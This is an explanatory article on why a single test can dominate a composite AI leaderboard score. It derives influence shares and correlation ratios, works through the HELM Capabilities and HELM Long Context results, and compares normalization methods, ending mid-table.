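# When one component dominates a composite AI evaluation score

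## What a composite score is and how one component comes to dominate it

A composite score is a single number computed from a system's results on several tests. School averages, university league tables and many leaderboards for AI language models use composite scores. Each test or measure in the composite is a component, and each question or task in a component is an item. The makers of a composite usually state how much each component counts, and this stated share is the component's nominal weight. Five components that count equally have a nominal weight of 20% each.

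A component's effect on the ranking depends on how much the models' scores on it differ, as well as on its nominal weight. A test on which all models score about the same has little effect even if its weight is large, while a test with widely spread scores can decide the ranking by itself. A component's influence share is the part of the variation in the composite, across the models compared (the model set), that the component accounts for. A component dominates when its influence share far exceeds its nominal weight, or when it alone decides a ranking. Dominance matters to anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard, and it matters more when a developer uses the score in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

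### Building a composite

Most of the craft comes from statistics about countries. The OECD and the European Commission (2008), in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, cite a review that found more than 160 such indicators. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* lays the work out in order, and its core carries over to AI models almost unchanged:

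1. Choose the components. The builder decides what the score should measure and picks tests for it. The guide warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.
2. Score every model on every component, for instance by the share of items it gets right.
3. Normalize, which means converting the components to a common scale. A mark from 1 to 10 and a share between 0 and 1 cannot go into the same average as they stand.
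4. Set the weights.
5. Combine the results, most simply by a weighted average. An average allows compensation: a good result on one component makes up for a bad result on another.
6. Rank the models by the result.

With $k$ components, weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to 1, and $x_{mj}$ for the normalized score of model $m$ on component $j$, the weighted average is

$$C_m = w_1 x_{m1} + w_2 x_{m2} + \dots + w_k x_{mk}.$$

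The guide then recommends that builders check the result. Its rule of thumb is that an indicator dominates the composite if their correlation is above 0.95.

People want one number because a table of twenty is hard to read and harder to act on. According to the OECD and European Commission handbook, a composite summarizes a complicated reality for decision-makers, gives the public something they can follow, and shows progress over time. The research group Epoch AI, for example, merges more than 45 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's page *Gemini 2.0 Flash* gives that Google model an index value of 135, with a 90% interval from 130 to 136.

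The handbook also warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions. Models with similar totals can be good at different things. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test questions by subject and found that, in its English-language results, 29.5% of model pairs swap order between science and "Art & Sports". Opponents of composites, whom the handbook calls non-aggregators, mainly object that the weights are arbitrary. Dominance is a separate problem, because even weights that everyone agrees on may have little to do with what drives the ranking.

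### A made-up example

Suppose a leaderboard averages a coding test and a reading test with equal weight. Five models range from 0.30 to 0.90 on coding and from 0.88 to 0.92 on reading. To make it as hard as possible for coding to dominate, suppose also that the reading test ranks the models in exactly the opposite order.

| Model | Coding | Reading | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.890 |
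| Q | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.820 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.750 |
| S | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.680 |
| T | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.610 |

The composite ranks the models in the same order as the coding test. The gap between two models in the composite is half their gap in coding plus half their gap in reading. No two models differ by more than 0.04 in reading, and every pair differs by more than that in coding, so coding determines the order of every pair. Neighbouring models are fifteen times as far apart in coding (0.15) as in reading (0.01), so the reading test would need a weight above 93.75% to reverse the ranking.

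Reading has little effect on the ranking because every model gets nearly the same number of points from it. It still supplies most of the points, with the average model getting 0.45 of its composite from reading and only 0.30 from coding, so a component's share of the points is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking.

The narrow range of reading scores may still reflect a real difference. A model that goes from 0.88 to 0.92 has cut its errors by a third, from 12% to 8%. *skLEP* (2025), a set of language-understanding tests for Slovak, raises this objection to simple averages. One extra point on a task where models score around 95 removes about a fifth of the remaining errors, while one extra point on a task where they score around 75 removes only a few per cent.

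Real tests can differ just as sharply in how widely they spread scores, even when they measure nearly the same skill. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models on 100 software tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Four of those models had scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on an older coding benchmark, DeepSWE. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32.5%. An equal-weight average of the two benchmarks would rank these four in their ExpertCrowd-SWE order, whatever their order on DeepSWE, because the smallest gap on the new tasks (3.6 points) is four times the whole range on the old ones (0.9 points). Part of the spread on the new tasks arose because the benchmark's makers chose final tasks that were difficult for frontier models.

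### What "high variance" can mean

People often say that one test dominates a composite score because it has "high variance". The phrase can mean the spread in scores between models, the spread between items, or the noise between repeated runs, and these have different effects.

A component's influence comes from the spread between models, which is how far apart their scores on that component are. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the seven models' scores span 35 points.

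Spread between items is how much one model's results vary from one item to the next, mostly because some items are harder. It determines how far a score might move if the makers had drawn another equally reasonable set of tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate this uncertainty at ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, depending on the model. Spread between items does not by itself give a component influence over how the composite ranks models. If every model solved the same 50 items out of 100 and failed the other 50, the spread would be about as large as possible, but every model would score 0.50 and the test would not affect the ranking.

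Scores vary between repeated runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, with five runs per task, this noise is between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent runs on individual tasks but the steadiest overall score, because the differences between runs cancelled out over the 100 tasks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity in which one model's total variance is the variance from the choice of questions plus the variance from repeated answers. Wang finds that when two models take the same questions, repeated answers typically account for most of the uncertainty about their difference. This is compatible with the ExpertCrowd-SWE figures, which show the reverse, because those describe each model's own score after averaging over five runs. In a paired comparison, much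 of the variation in question difficulty cancels because both models face it.

Noise can also spread out models' scores. If twenty equally able models each have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly on a 50-item test, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and a composite will count that variation as a difference in ability. A short, noisy test can therefore have more influence on the composite than it should.

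### Whole rankings and close comparisons

In the made-up example, coding dominates the whole ranking. A component can also decide a close comparison between two models without dominating the ranking. Suppose that five tests spread the models about equally, and two models tie on four of them. The fifth test then decides which of the two ranks higher, although it has about as much influence on the overall ranking as the other tests. Conversely, if two models have identical coding scores, the reading test alone decides their order, even on a leaderboard that coding dominates.

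In *Position*, a paper on claims that a model is "state of the art", Oh (2026) measures the close-comparison case with a breakdown point, the smallest share of the component datasets whose removal reverses the order of two models. Oh considers a lead fragile when that share is a fifth or less. Among the top 20 models on a leaderboard for MMLU, an exam collection with 57 subjects, 35% of pairs were fragile. On a set of forecasting datasets, the figure was 57% with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors, since squaring lets one anomalous dataset outweigh the rest. The test is harsh because it removes the datasets whose loss hurts the leader most (up to 11 of the 57 subjects for MMLU).

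A narrow lead can be stable. Oh points out that a model that is slightly better on nearly every task keeps its rank when any one task is removed, while a model whose larger lead comes from a few outliers may not.

Dominance is not always a fault. If every model does well on reading and only some can code, the coding test may be the only one that helps a buyer choose between them. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call the spread between models' scores signal, and treat a wide spread as a virtue in a benchmark. They compared small models trained on 25 different bodies of text, then checked whether each benchmark ranked larger models trained on the same texts in the same order. The ratio of spread to noise predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.79, while spread alone predicted it poorly. So a component's influence is reasonable if its spread is well above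 its noise and it measures something the composite is meant to measure. The second condition requires a judgement about the composite's purpose, which statistics can't settle.

### HELM and the result of March 2025

HELM is a well-documented case. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), describes it as an open-source framework for testing models reproducibly and transparently. HELM's term for such a component is "scenario". The first version, now called HELM Classic, appeared in November 2022. It covered many scenarios and seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

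That breadth made HELM heavy to run. A year later, in *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues cut it down to a benchmark of capabilities alone, and warned readers not to over-interpret its rankings or those of any other benchmark. Later leaderboards covered safety, medicine, images, audio and several languages. One of the last was Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), where Arabic.AI LLM-X, whose maker helped produce the leaderboard, had the highest mean score and came first on six of the seven tests. A lead like that is unlikely to depend on one component.

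HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* took effect on June 1, 2026. Volunteers now maintain the software as best they can, and the code and leaderboards remain available, but the maintainers will not add new features or new leaderboard evaluations.

Stanford CRFM published HELM Capabilities on March 20, 2025. It compared 22 models on five scenarios, one for each capability, and ranked them by the mean of their five scores. HELM Classic and HELM Lite had instead ranked models by how often each one beat the others. Four of the five scores were already proportions between 0 and 1. WildBench rated models from 1 to 10, so CRFM rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. Each scenario thus had a nominal weight of 20%.

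| Scenario | What it tests | Items | Best model, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General and professional knowledge | 1,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPQA | Graduate-level reasoning | 448 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 541 | Palmyra-X-004 |
| WildBench | Dialogue | 1,000 | DeepSeek v3 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

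Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 with 0.665. All three date from around the start of 2025, several generations before the models in ExpertCrowd-SWE. CRFM wrote that Gemini 2.0 Flash led "primarily due to its high score on Omni-MATH", and noted that another model usually did best on a given scenario.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead of 0.005 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the mean of five scores is a lead of 0.025 in their sum, which is what a model gains by solving 25 more of the 1,000 Omni-MATH problems. If Gemini 2.0 Flash led by more than that on Omni-MATH, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead on the other four scenarios combined and would have ranked higher on a leaderboard without Omni-MATH. One scenario in five is the share at which Oh calls a lead fragile.

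The effect went beyond the top two places. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did surprisingly badly on Omni-MATH, and CRFM reported that this affected their overall ranks. Whether that was unfair depends on what the reader wanted from the table. The top-ranked model was the right one for help with olympiad problems, but a reader who wanted a dialogue partner had reason to consider DeepSeek v3, two rows below.

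## Measuring how much each component drives the ranking

Stanford CRFM attributed Gemini 2.0 Flash's first place to one high score, on Omni-MATH. The influence share quantifies how much each component drives the ranking. Anyone with the table of scores can calculate it in a spreadsheet.

### The influence share

The calculation starts from the variance of the composite, which is the average squared distance of the models' composite scores from their mean. A larger variance means the scores are more spread out. The covariance of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their own means. It is positive when models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The covariance of a set of scores with itself is its variance.

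Write $C$ for the composite and $x_j$ for the models' scores on component $j$. The variance of $C$ is the covariance of $C$ with $C$. Replacing one of those two $C$s by the weighted sum that defines it gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathrm{Cov}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k,\; C) = w_1\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, C) + \dots + w_k\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, C).$$

Dividing both sides by $\mathrm{Var}(C)$ leaves $k$ terms that add up to 1. The term for component $j$ is its influence share:

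$$s_j = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)} = \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j\,\rho_j}{\sigma_C}.$$

In the second form, $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_C$ are the standard deviations of the component and the composite, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between them. So a component gets a large share if it has a large weight and its scores vary widely across models and rank them much as the composite does. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of exams and mental tests, call this quantity an effective weight. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces it to work by Stanley and Wang from 1968.

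In the made-up leaderboard of coding and reading, the coding scores have a variance of 0.045 and the reading scores 0.0002. Their covariance is −0.003, because the models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The composite has a variance of 0.0098. Coding's covariance with the composite is 0.5 × 0.045 + 0.5 × (−0.003) = 0.021, so its share is 0.5 × 0.021 / 0.0098, or 107%. The same steps give reading a share of −7%.

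A negative share means that models with high scores on a component tend to have low composites. A better reading score still raises a model's composite. But the models that score highest on reading here score lowest on coding, so adding reading narrows the differences in composite score that coding creates. Coding's share exceeds 100% because reading's share is negative and the shares must sum to 100%.

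Scores on real tests can also be negatively correlated. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) ran 35 models on 19 English and Japanese tests. Scores on NIILC, a question-answering test that includes questions about Japanese history, geography and society, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests. NIILC could therefore have a negative share in an average made up mainly of English tests.

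Positive correlation between components raises their shares, even when all components have the same weight and spread. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages three indicators of staff performance, publications, teaching and administration, which all have the same variance. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The formula gives publications a share of 22.7% and the other two 38.6% each. Lecturers who are good at teaching tend to be good at administration too, so the two indicators together move people further up or down the list.

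Near-duplicate tests are an extreme case. In Saito and colleagues' data, scores on the programming test HumanEval and its Japanese translation correlate at 0.98, so a leaderboard that includes both nearly counts one test twice.

### The HELM Long Context table

On September 29, 2025, Stanford CRFM published HELM Long Context, a leaderboard of how well models handle very long inputs. It ranks models by the plain mean of their scores on five tests, so each test has a nominal weight of 20%. Each test has 100 items, with inputs of up to about 128,000 words.

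- RULER SQuAD asks questions whose answer is in one short passage, hidden among many irrelevant ones. A response scores if it contains the expected answer.
- RULER HotPotQA has the same set-up and scoring, but the model must combine facts from more than one passage.
- ∞Bench En.MC asks multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel.
- ∞Bench En.Sum asks for a summary of a novel's plot and measures its overlap with a reference summary, using a metric called ROUGE-L.
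- OpenAI-MRCR hides several identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the response to one of them, for instance the second poem about tapirs. The score is the similarity between the two texts, or zero if the model leaves out a required string of characters at the start.

CRFM's announcement speaks of ten models, but its results cover eleven:

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | En.MC | En.Sum | MRCR | Mean |
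|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 |
| Nova Premier | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.500 |
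| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.497 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.469 |
| Nova Lite | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.113 | 0.170 | 0.395 |
| Nova Pro | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.392 |

Applying the formula to the five score columns gives these shares:

| Test | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Correlation with the mean | Influence share |
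|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 20% | 0.106 | 0.97 | 33.6% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 20% | 0.104 | 0.96 | 32.8% |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 20% | 0.063 | 0.82 | 16.9% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 20% | 0.045 | 0.81 | 11.9% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 20% | 0.021 | 0.72 | 4.8% |

The two RULER tests have 40% of the nominal weight and 66% of the influence. Both also pass the European Commission guide's threshold for dominance, a correlation above 0.95 with the composite. A leaderboard that averaged only these two tests would have the same top five in the same order.

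Summarization barely affects the ranking. Llama 4 Scout has the best En.Sum score of all eleven models but ranks eighth. Its lead over GPT-4.1 on that test raises its mean by 0.0004, while its deficit on SQuAD lowers it by 0.04. The full gap between the best and worst summarizers changes the mean by only 0.013.

Like reading in the made-up example, En.MC supplies the most points, about 35% of the average model's total, but it has only half the influence of either RULER test.

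Much of the RULER tests' influence comes from their agreement with each other and with the rest of the table. Multiplying out the formula splits each share into two parts:

$$s_j = \frac{w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)} + \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{w_j w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

Part of a component's share of the variance comes from its own spread, and the rest comes from its covariance with each of the other components. For SQuAD, own spread accounts for 11.9 of the 33.6 percentage points. Across all five tests, own spread accounts for only 30% of the variance of the mean, and covariances between tests account for the rest. SQuAD and HotPotQA correlate at 0.91, which is unsurprising because both are question-answering tests from the same benchmark.

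The formula divides each covariance equally between the two components involved, a convention that cannbe proven correct by calculation. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows geometrically that a component has an unambiguous unique contribution to the variance of a composite only if the components are uncorrelated. For HELM Long Context, it is therefore safer to say that the RULER pair has about two thirds of the influence than to interpret the 0.8-point difference between SQuAD and HotPotQA.

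The share reflects luck as well as ability. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, separates the two in an illustrative exam with 100 multiple-choice items and four longer questions. The multiple-choice part supplies 60% of the possible points and accounts for 58% of the variation in true scores, which are the average scores people would get over all equivalent versions of the exam. But the four longer questions produce 68% of the variation due to error, because four questions leave far more to chance than a hundred do.

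### Why some tests spread models more than others

En.Sum has little influence on the ranking mainly because of its metric. ROUGE-L gives credit for words that appear in the same order in the model's summary and the reference. Two good summaries of a novel can describe the same events in different words, so even a strong model scores low, while a weak summary still gets some credit for common words. The eleven models' scores all lie between 0.110 and 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the same summaries on a different scale would change how much En.Sum influences the ranking.

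Saturation compresses scores from the other end. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Across 60 text benchmarks, a benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the test questions private made little difference. A composite that keeps the same tests for years will therefore tend to shift influence from its older components to its newer ones, even if the announced weights stay the same.

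A test can still influence the ranking when most models score highly on it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on identifying what a user wants from a short message, and counts a test as saturated when more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. En.MC would count as saturated by that rule, since nine of the eleven models on HELM Long Context exceed 80% on it. But its scores range from 0.72 to 0.97, and of the five tests, its influence share (16.9%) is the closest to its nominal weight.

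A hard test does not necessarily separate models well either. In the same comparison of 41 models, the best model reached only 53.7% on Powerplay11, the hardest test, but scores varied most widely on Curekart and Sofmattress. Similarly, no model on HELM Long Context scores above 0.256 on MRCR, and the test has less influence than its nominal weight suggests.

The widest spreads tend to come from skills that some models have and others lack. Saito and colleagues found that Japanese models trained from scratch were competitive on most Japanese tests but not on arithmetic or programming. On MGSM, a set of school-level arithmetic problems in Japanese, the 35 models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.246, more than twice that of RULER SQuAD. Sampling error from the test's 250 items was only about 0.032, so nearly all of that spread came from real differences between the models. On NIILC, the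 gap between the models with the least and the most Japanese ability was about 40 points, and training on Japanese text largely explained it.

A composite that combines such a test with a narrow text-overlap metric will mostly rank models by whether they have the skill.

### Splitting the gap between two models

An influence share describes the whole ranking. For a single pair of models, a simpler sum gives the exact reason that one is ahead. The gap between models $a$ and $b$ is

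$$C_a - C_b = w_1(x_{a1} - x_{b1}) + \dots + w_k(x_{ak} - x_{bk}),$$

so each component contributes its weight times the difference in scores. The table does this for three pairs on HELM Long Context. A plus sign means that the test favours the model named first.

| Test | GPT-4.1 mini over Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1 mini | Nova Lite over Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | −0.0060 | +0.0120 | 0 |
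| RULER HotPotQA | +0.0180 | +0.0120 | −0.0040 |
| ∞Bench En.MC | −0.0100 | +0.0300 | +0.0060 |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | +0.0018 | +0.0028 | +0.0076 |
| OpenAI-MRCR | −0.0016 | +0.0012 | +0.0024 |
| Total | +0.0022 | +0.0580 | +0.0120 |

GPT-4.1 mini ranks second only because of HotPotQA. In the composite score, its HotPotQA advantage over Gemini 2.0 Flash is eight times its overall lead, and it trails by 0.0158 on the other four tests combined. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have ranked second if GPT-4.1 mini had given two fewer correct answers out of 100 on HotPotQA. Sampling error could easily produce a larger change than that.

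GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.1 mini is much more secure, since every test contributes to it. More than half of the lead comes from En.MC, which has only half as much influence on the overall ranking as SQuAD.

Stanford CRFM observed that larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, except that Amazon's Nova Lite scored above the larger Nova Pro. Nearly two thirds of Nova Lite's lead comes from En.Sum, which has the smallest influence share of any test and hardly affects the rest of the table. The RULER tests barely separate the two models. Someone choosing between two models should therefore break down the gap between their scores test by test rather than rely on the influence shares.

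### Shares change with the model set

Variance gives extra weight to models far from the average. On HELM Long Context, the top model, GPT-4.1, and the bottom three account for 83% of the variance of the mean, so the components' shares for the full table mostly reflect how those four models differ from the rest.

Leaving out these four gives a different picture. For the seven models ranked second to eighth, the shares are:

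| Test | All eleven models | Second to eighth only |
|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 33.6% | 47.4% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 32.8% | 36.9% |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 16.9% | −1.7% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 11.9% | 22.3% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 4.8% | −4.9% |

MRCR's share nearly doubles, and two tests now have slightly negative shares. Among these seven models, the best on En.MC (Nova Premier) ranks fifth and the best on En.Sum (Llama 4 Scout) ranks last. With so few models, the exact figures are unreliable, and adding one model could turn the small negative shares positive. Still, only the list of models differs between the two columns, while the weights, tests and scores stay the same.

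The same thing happens with other ways of dividing up variance. *TabReliBench* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data and splits the variation in their scores into differences between datasets, differences between models, and interactions between the two. Among recent models of a similar type, differences between datasets dominated on accuracy and similar measures. With five classical methods added, differences between models and interactions accounted for more of the variation on tasks that involve predicting a number.

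A published share is incomplete without the list of models used to compute it. CRFM picked its models for their strong results on HELM Capabilities, and a less selective list could have produced different shares. A buyer choosing among four models should compute the shares using only those four.

### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues object to the influence share. A share can be negative, so they argue that it cannot be a literal piece of the variance. They also point out that covariance captures only straight-line relationships. They prefer the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

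$$\eta_j^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[C \mid x_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[C \mid x_j]$ is the average composite among models (or countries, or universities) with a given score on component $j$. To estimate the ratio, one fits a smooth curve to the composite as a function of the component, then divides the variance of the curve's heights at the data points by the variance of the composite. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Paruolo and colleagues interpret it as the fraction of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold the component fixed.

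When the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation $\rho_j^2$. If the components are also uncorrelated, it equals the influence share. When the curve is not straight, the correlation ratio and the squared correlation can differ a good deal. For example, if the composite is high for countries with very low or very high scores on a component and low for those in between, the correlation could be near zero while the correlation ratio is large.

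A weighted average is a sum, so the influence shares add up to exactly 100% of the composite's variance, even when the relationships between components are curved. The correlation ratios can add up to more than 1.

In the dean's example, teaching has 1.7 times the influence share of publications and 2.9 times the correlation ratio of publications. In practice, the two measures differ more when components are correlated. On HELM Long Context, the correlation ratios from straight-line fits are 0.94 for SQuAD, 0.93 for HotPotQA, 0.67 for En.MC, 0.65 for MRCR and 0.51 for En.Sum. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they give En.Sum 14%, almost three times its influence share.

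En.Sum has such a high correlation ratio because models that summarize well also tend to do well on the other tests. If CRFM dropped En.Sum from the mean, its ratio with the new mean would still be 0.47. So the ratio measures how well a component predicts the composite, even if the component contributes nothing to it. A component with no weight has an influence share of zero, which makes the share a better measure of what drives a ranking, although it is occasionally negative.

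Fitting a curve also takes more data than most AI leaderboards have. Paruolo and colleagues applied their method to an index of governance covering about fifty African countries. The ratio for one of the index's five components, participation and human rights, ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on how smooth they made the curve. With eleven models, a flexible curve could follow almost any pattern of noise.

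Their main results concern larger sets, where the method is more reliable. The 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' welfare, weighted life expectancy and income at 33% each, adult literacy at 22% and enrolment in education at 11%. Across 142 countries, the correlation ratios were 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.84 for income, 0.78 for literacy and 0.81 for enrolment. Enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but predicted the index just as well. The four components correlated at 0.74 on average, so each ranked the countries in roughly the same order, and the paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic".

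In the study's two university rankings, measured importance differed from the announced weights in other ways. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescaled the ratios to add up to 100% in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a short version of the same work. In the 2008 Shanghai ranking, six indicators with weights of 10% or 20% all had rescaled ratios between 15% and 19%. In the Times Higher Education Supplement ranking of the same year, employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but a rescaled ratio of 24%, while staff per student had a weight of 20% but a ratio of 9%. Opinion surveys of academics and employers together made up half of the announced weight and about 60% of the measured importance.

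Announced and measured importance can also agree. The 2010 Human Development Index gave health, education and income equal weight, and all three had ratios between 0.84 and 0.90. The components had similar spreads and similar correlations with one another, so equal weights gave them roughly equal importance.

### When announced weights are out of reach

Changing a component's weight cannot always reduce its importance, as measured by the correlation ratio, to the level the composite's makers intended. Suppose two components have a positive correlation $r$. A composite that gives all its weight to the first correlates perfectly with the first and at $r$ with the second. Moving any weight to the second raises its correlation with the composite relative to the first's, so the second's correlation ratio can never fall below $r^2$ times the first's. For RULER SQuAD and HotPotQA, $r^2$ is 0.84,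 so no weighted average of the two could make one half as important as the other by this measure.

Paruolo and colleagues show that, for linear relationships, each set of targets for the components' relative importance has exactly one set of weights that meets it and adds up to 1. If any of those weights is negative, no set of positive weights can meet the targets. They tested five indexes, using the announced weights as targets. Four of them, including both university rankings and the 2009 Human Development Index, needed negative weights.

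A negative weight would penalize a country or a model for doing better, which few makers of a ranking could defend. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from an index of how 58 countries govern their oil, gas and mining sectors. The index's makers gave reporting practices a weight of 40% and three other components 20% each. The rescaled correlation ratios were 30% for reporting practices and 21%, 28% and 21% for the others. For these ratios to match the assigned weights, reporting practices would need a weight of 1.30, and "safeguards and quality controls" would need a weight of −0.46.

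When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the best solution put almost all the weight on reporting practices and essentially none on the other three components. The correlation ratios for those three were still between 19% and 26%, because reporting practices correlates with all of them. This is the same effect as with En.Sum, and it makes the correlation ratio a poor target for setting weights, since using it here would mean dropping three of the four components even though all four would still appear important.

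Becker and colleagues also split each ratio into a part due to the component itself and a part due to its correlation with the others. They remove from a component whatever the other components can predict, then measure how strongly the composite varies with the remainder. They applied this to the Good Country Index, which ranks 125 countries by their contribution to the wider world. International peace and security has a weight of one seventh in the index, but its rescaled ratio was only 1.7%. Its correlated part was negative because countries that did well on it tended to do worse on the other six components. Even the best positive weights raised that ratio only to 5.5%. Becker and colleagues regard such negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem. For an earlier index with negative correlations, analysts recommended showing the components side by side instead of adding them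 up.

The difficulty disappears when components correlate only weakly. Becker and colleagues examined an index of how well European landscapes retain water, with five equally weighted components and data for 4,789 river basins. The steepness of the land had a rescaled ratio of 31%, and groundwater had 10%. Cutting the weight of steepness from 20% to 10%, raising the weight of groundwater from 20% to 29%, and making smaller changes to the other three weights brought all five ratios to 20%.

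Influence shares do not have the same limitation. With two components, a component with no weight has no share, so gradually moving all the weight from one to the other produces every possible split. With more components, some set of positive weights produces any positive target shares, provided that no component is an exact weighted sum of the others. An announced importance of 40% may therefore be impossible under one measure of importance but achievable with different weights under another, and few makers of composite scores specify which measure they mean.

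## Putting components on a common scale

On HELM Long Context, the summarization test En.Sum barely affects the ranking because its scores fall in a narrow range. Normalization can spread them out. The builder of a composite can choose among several formulas, and each gives more influence to different components.

### Rescaling changes the weights

Most normalizations subtract one number from a component's scores and divide the result by another. Write $a_j$ for the number subtracted on component $j$ and $b_j$ for the divisor. The composite is then

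$$C_m = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_{mj} - a_j}{b_j} = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{b_j}\,x_{mj} \;-\; \sum_j \frac{w_j a_j}{b_j}.$$

Subtracting the same number from every model's score on a component shifts all the composite scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The number those scores are then divided by can change the ranking, because halving it is the same as doubling the component's weight.

| Normalization | Formula | What it equalizes | Which components gain |
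|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | $x$ | The value of one raw point | Those with widely spread scores |
| Chance-corrected | $(x - c)/(1 - c)$, with $c$ the score from guessing | The scores of a guesser (0) and a perfect model (1) | Those that are easy to guess |
| Min–max | $(x - \min)/(\max - \min)$ | The distance from worst to best model | Those with a narrow range |
| z-score | $(x - \mu)/\sigma$, with the models' mean and standard deviation | The standard deviation | Those with a small standard deviation |
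| Relative error reduction | $(x - b)/(1 - b)$, with $b$ a baseline model's score | The value of removing all the baseline's errors | Those the baseline has nearly mastered |
| Ratio to a reference | $x/r$, with $r$ the reference system's score | The reference system's score (1) | Those where the reference scores low |
| Human-normalized | $(x - g)/(h - g)$, with $g$ for random play and $h$ for a human | The scores of random play (0) and a human (1) | Those where humans barely beat random play |

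The next table applies all but the last of these formulas to HELM Long Context, because Stanford CRFM published no human scores. It lists the raw-score weights that would give the same ranking as equal weights on the normalized scores. The chance correction assumes that each En.MC question has four options.

| Test | Raw | Chance-corrected | Min–max | z-score | Error reduction against GPT-4.1 | Ratio to GPT-4.1 nano | Ratio to Nova Pro |
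|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 20% | 18.8% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 17.6% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 20% | 18.8% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 20% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 70.2% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | 20% | 18.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 2.5% | 43.5% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 20% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% | 28.9% | 40.6% |

GPT-4.1 stays first under all of them. The places behind it change:

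| Normalization | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
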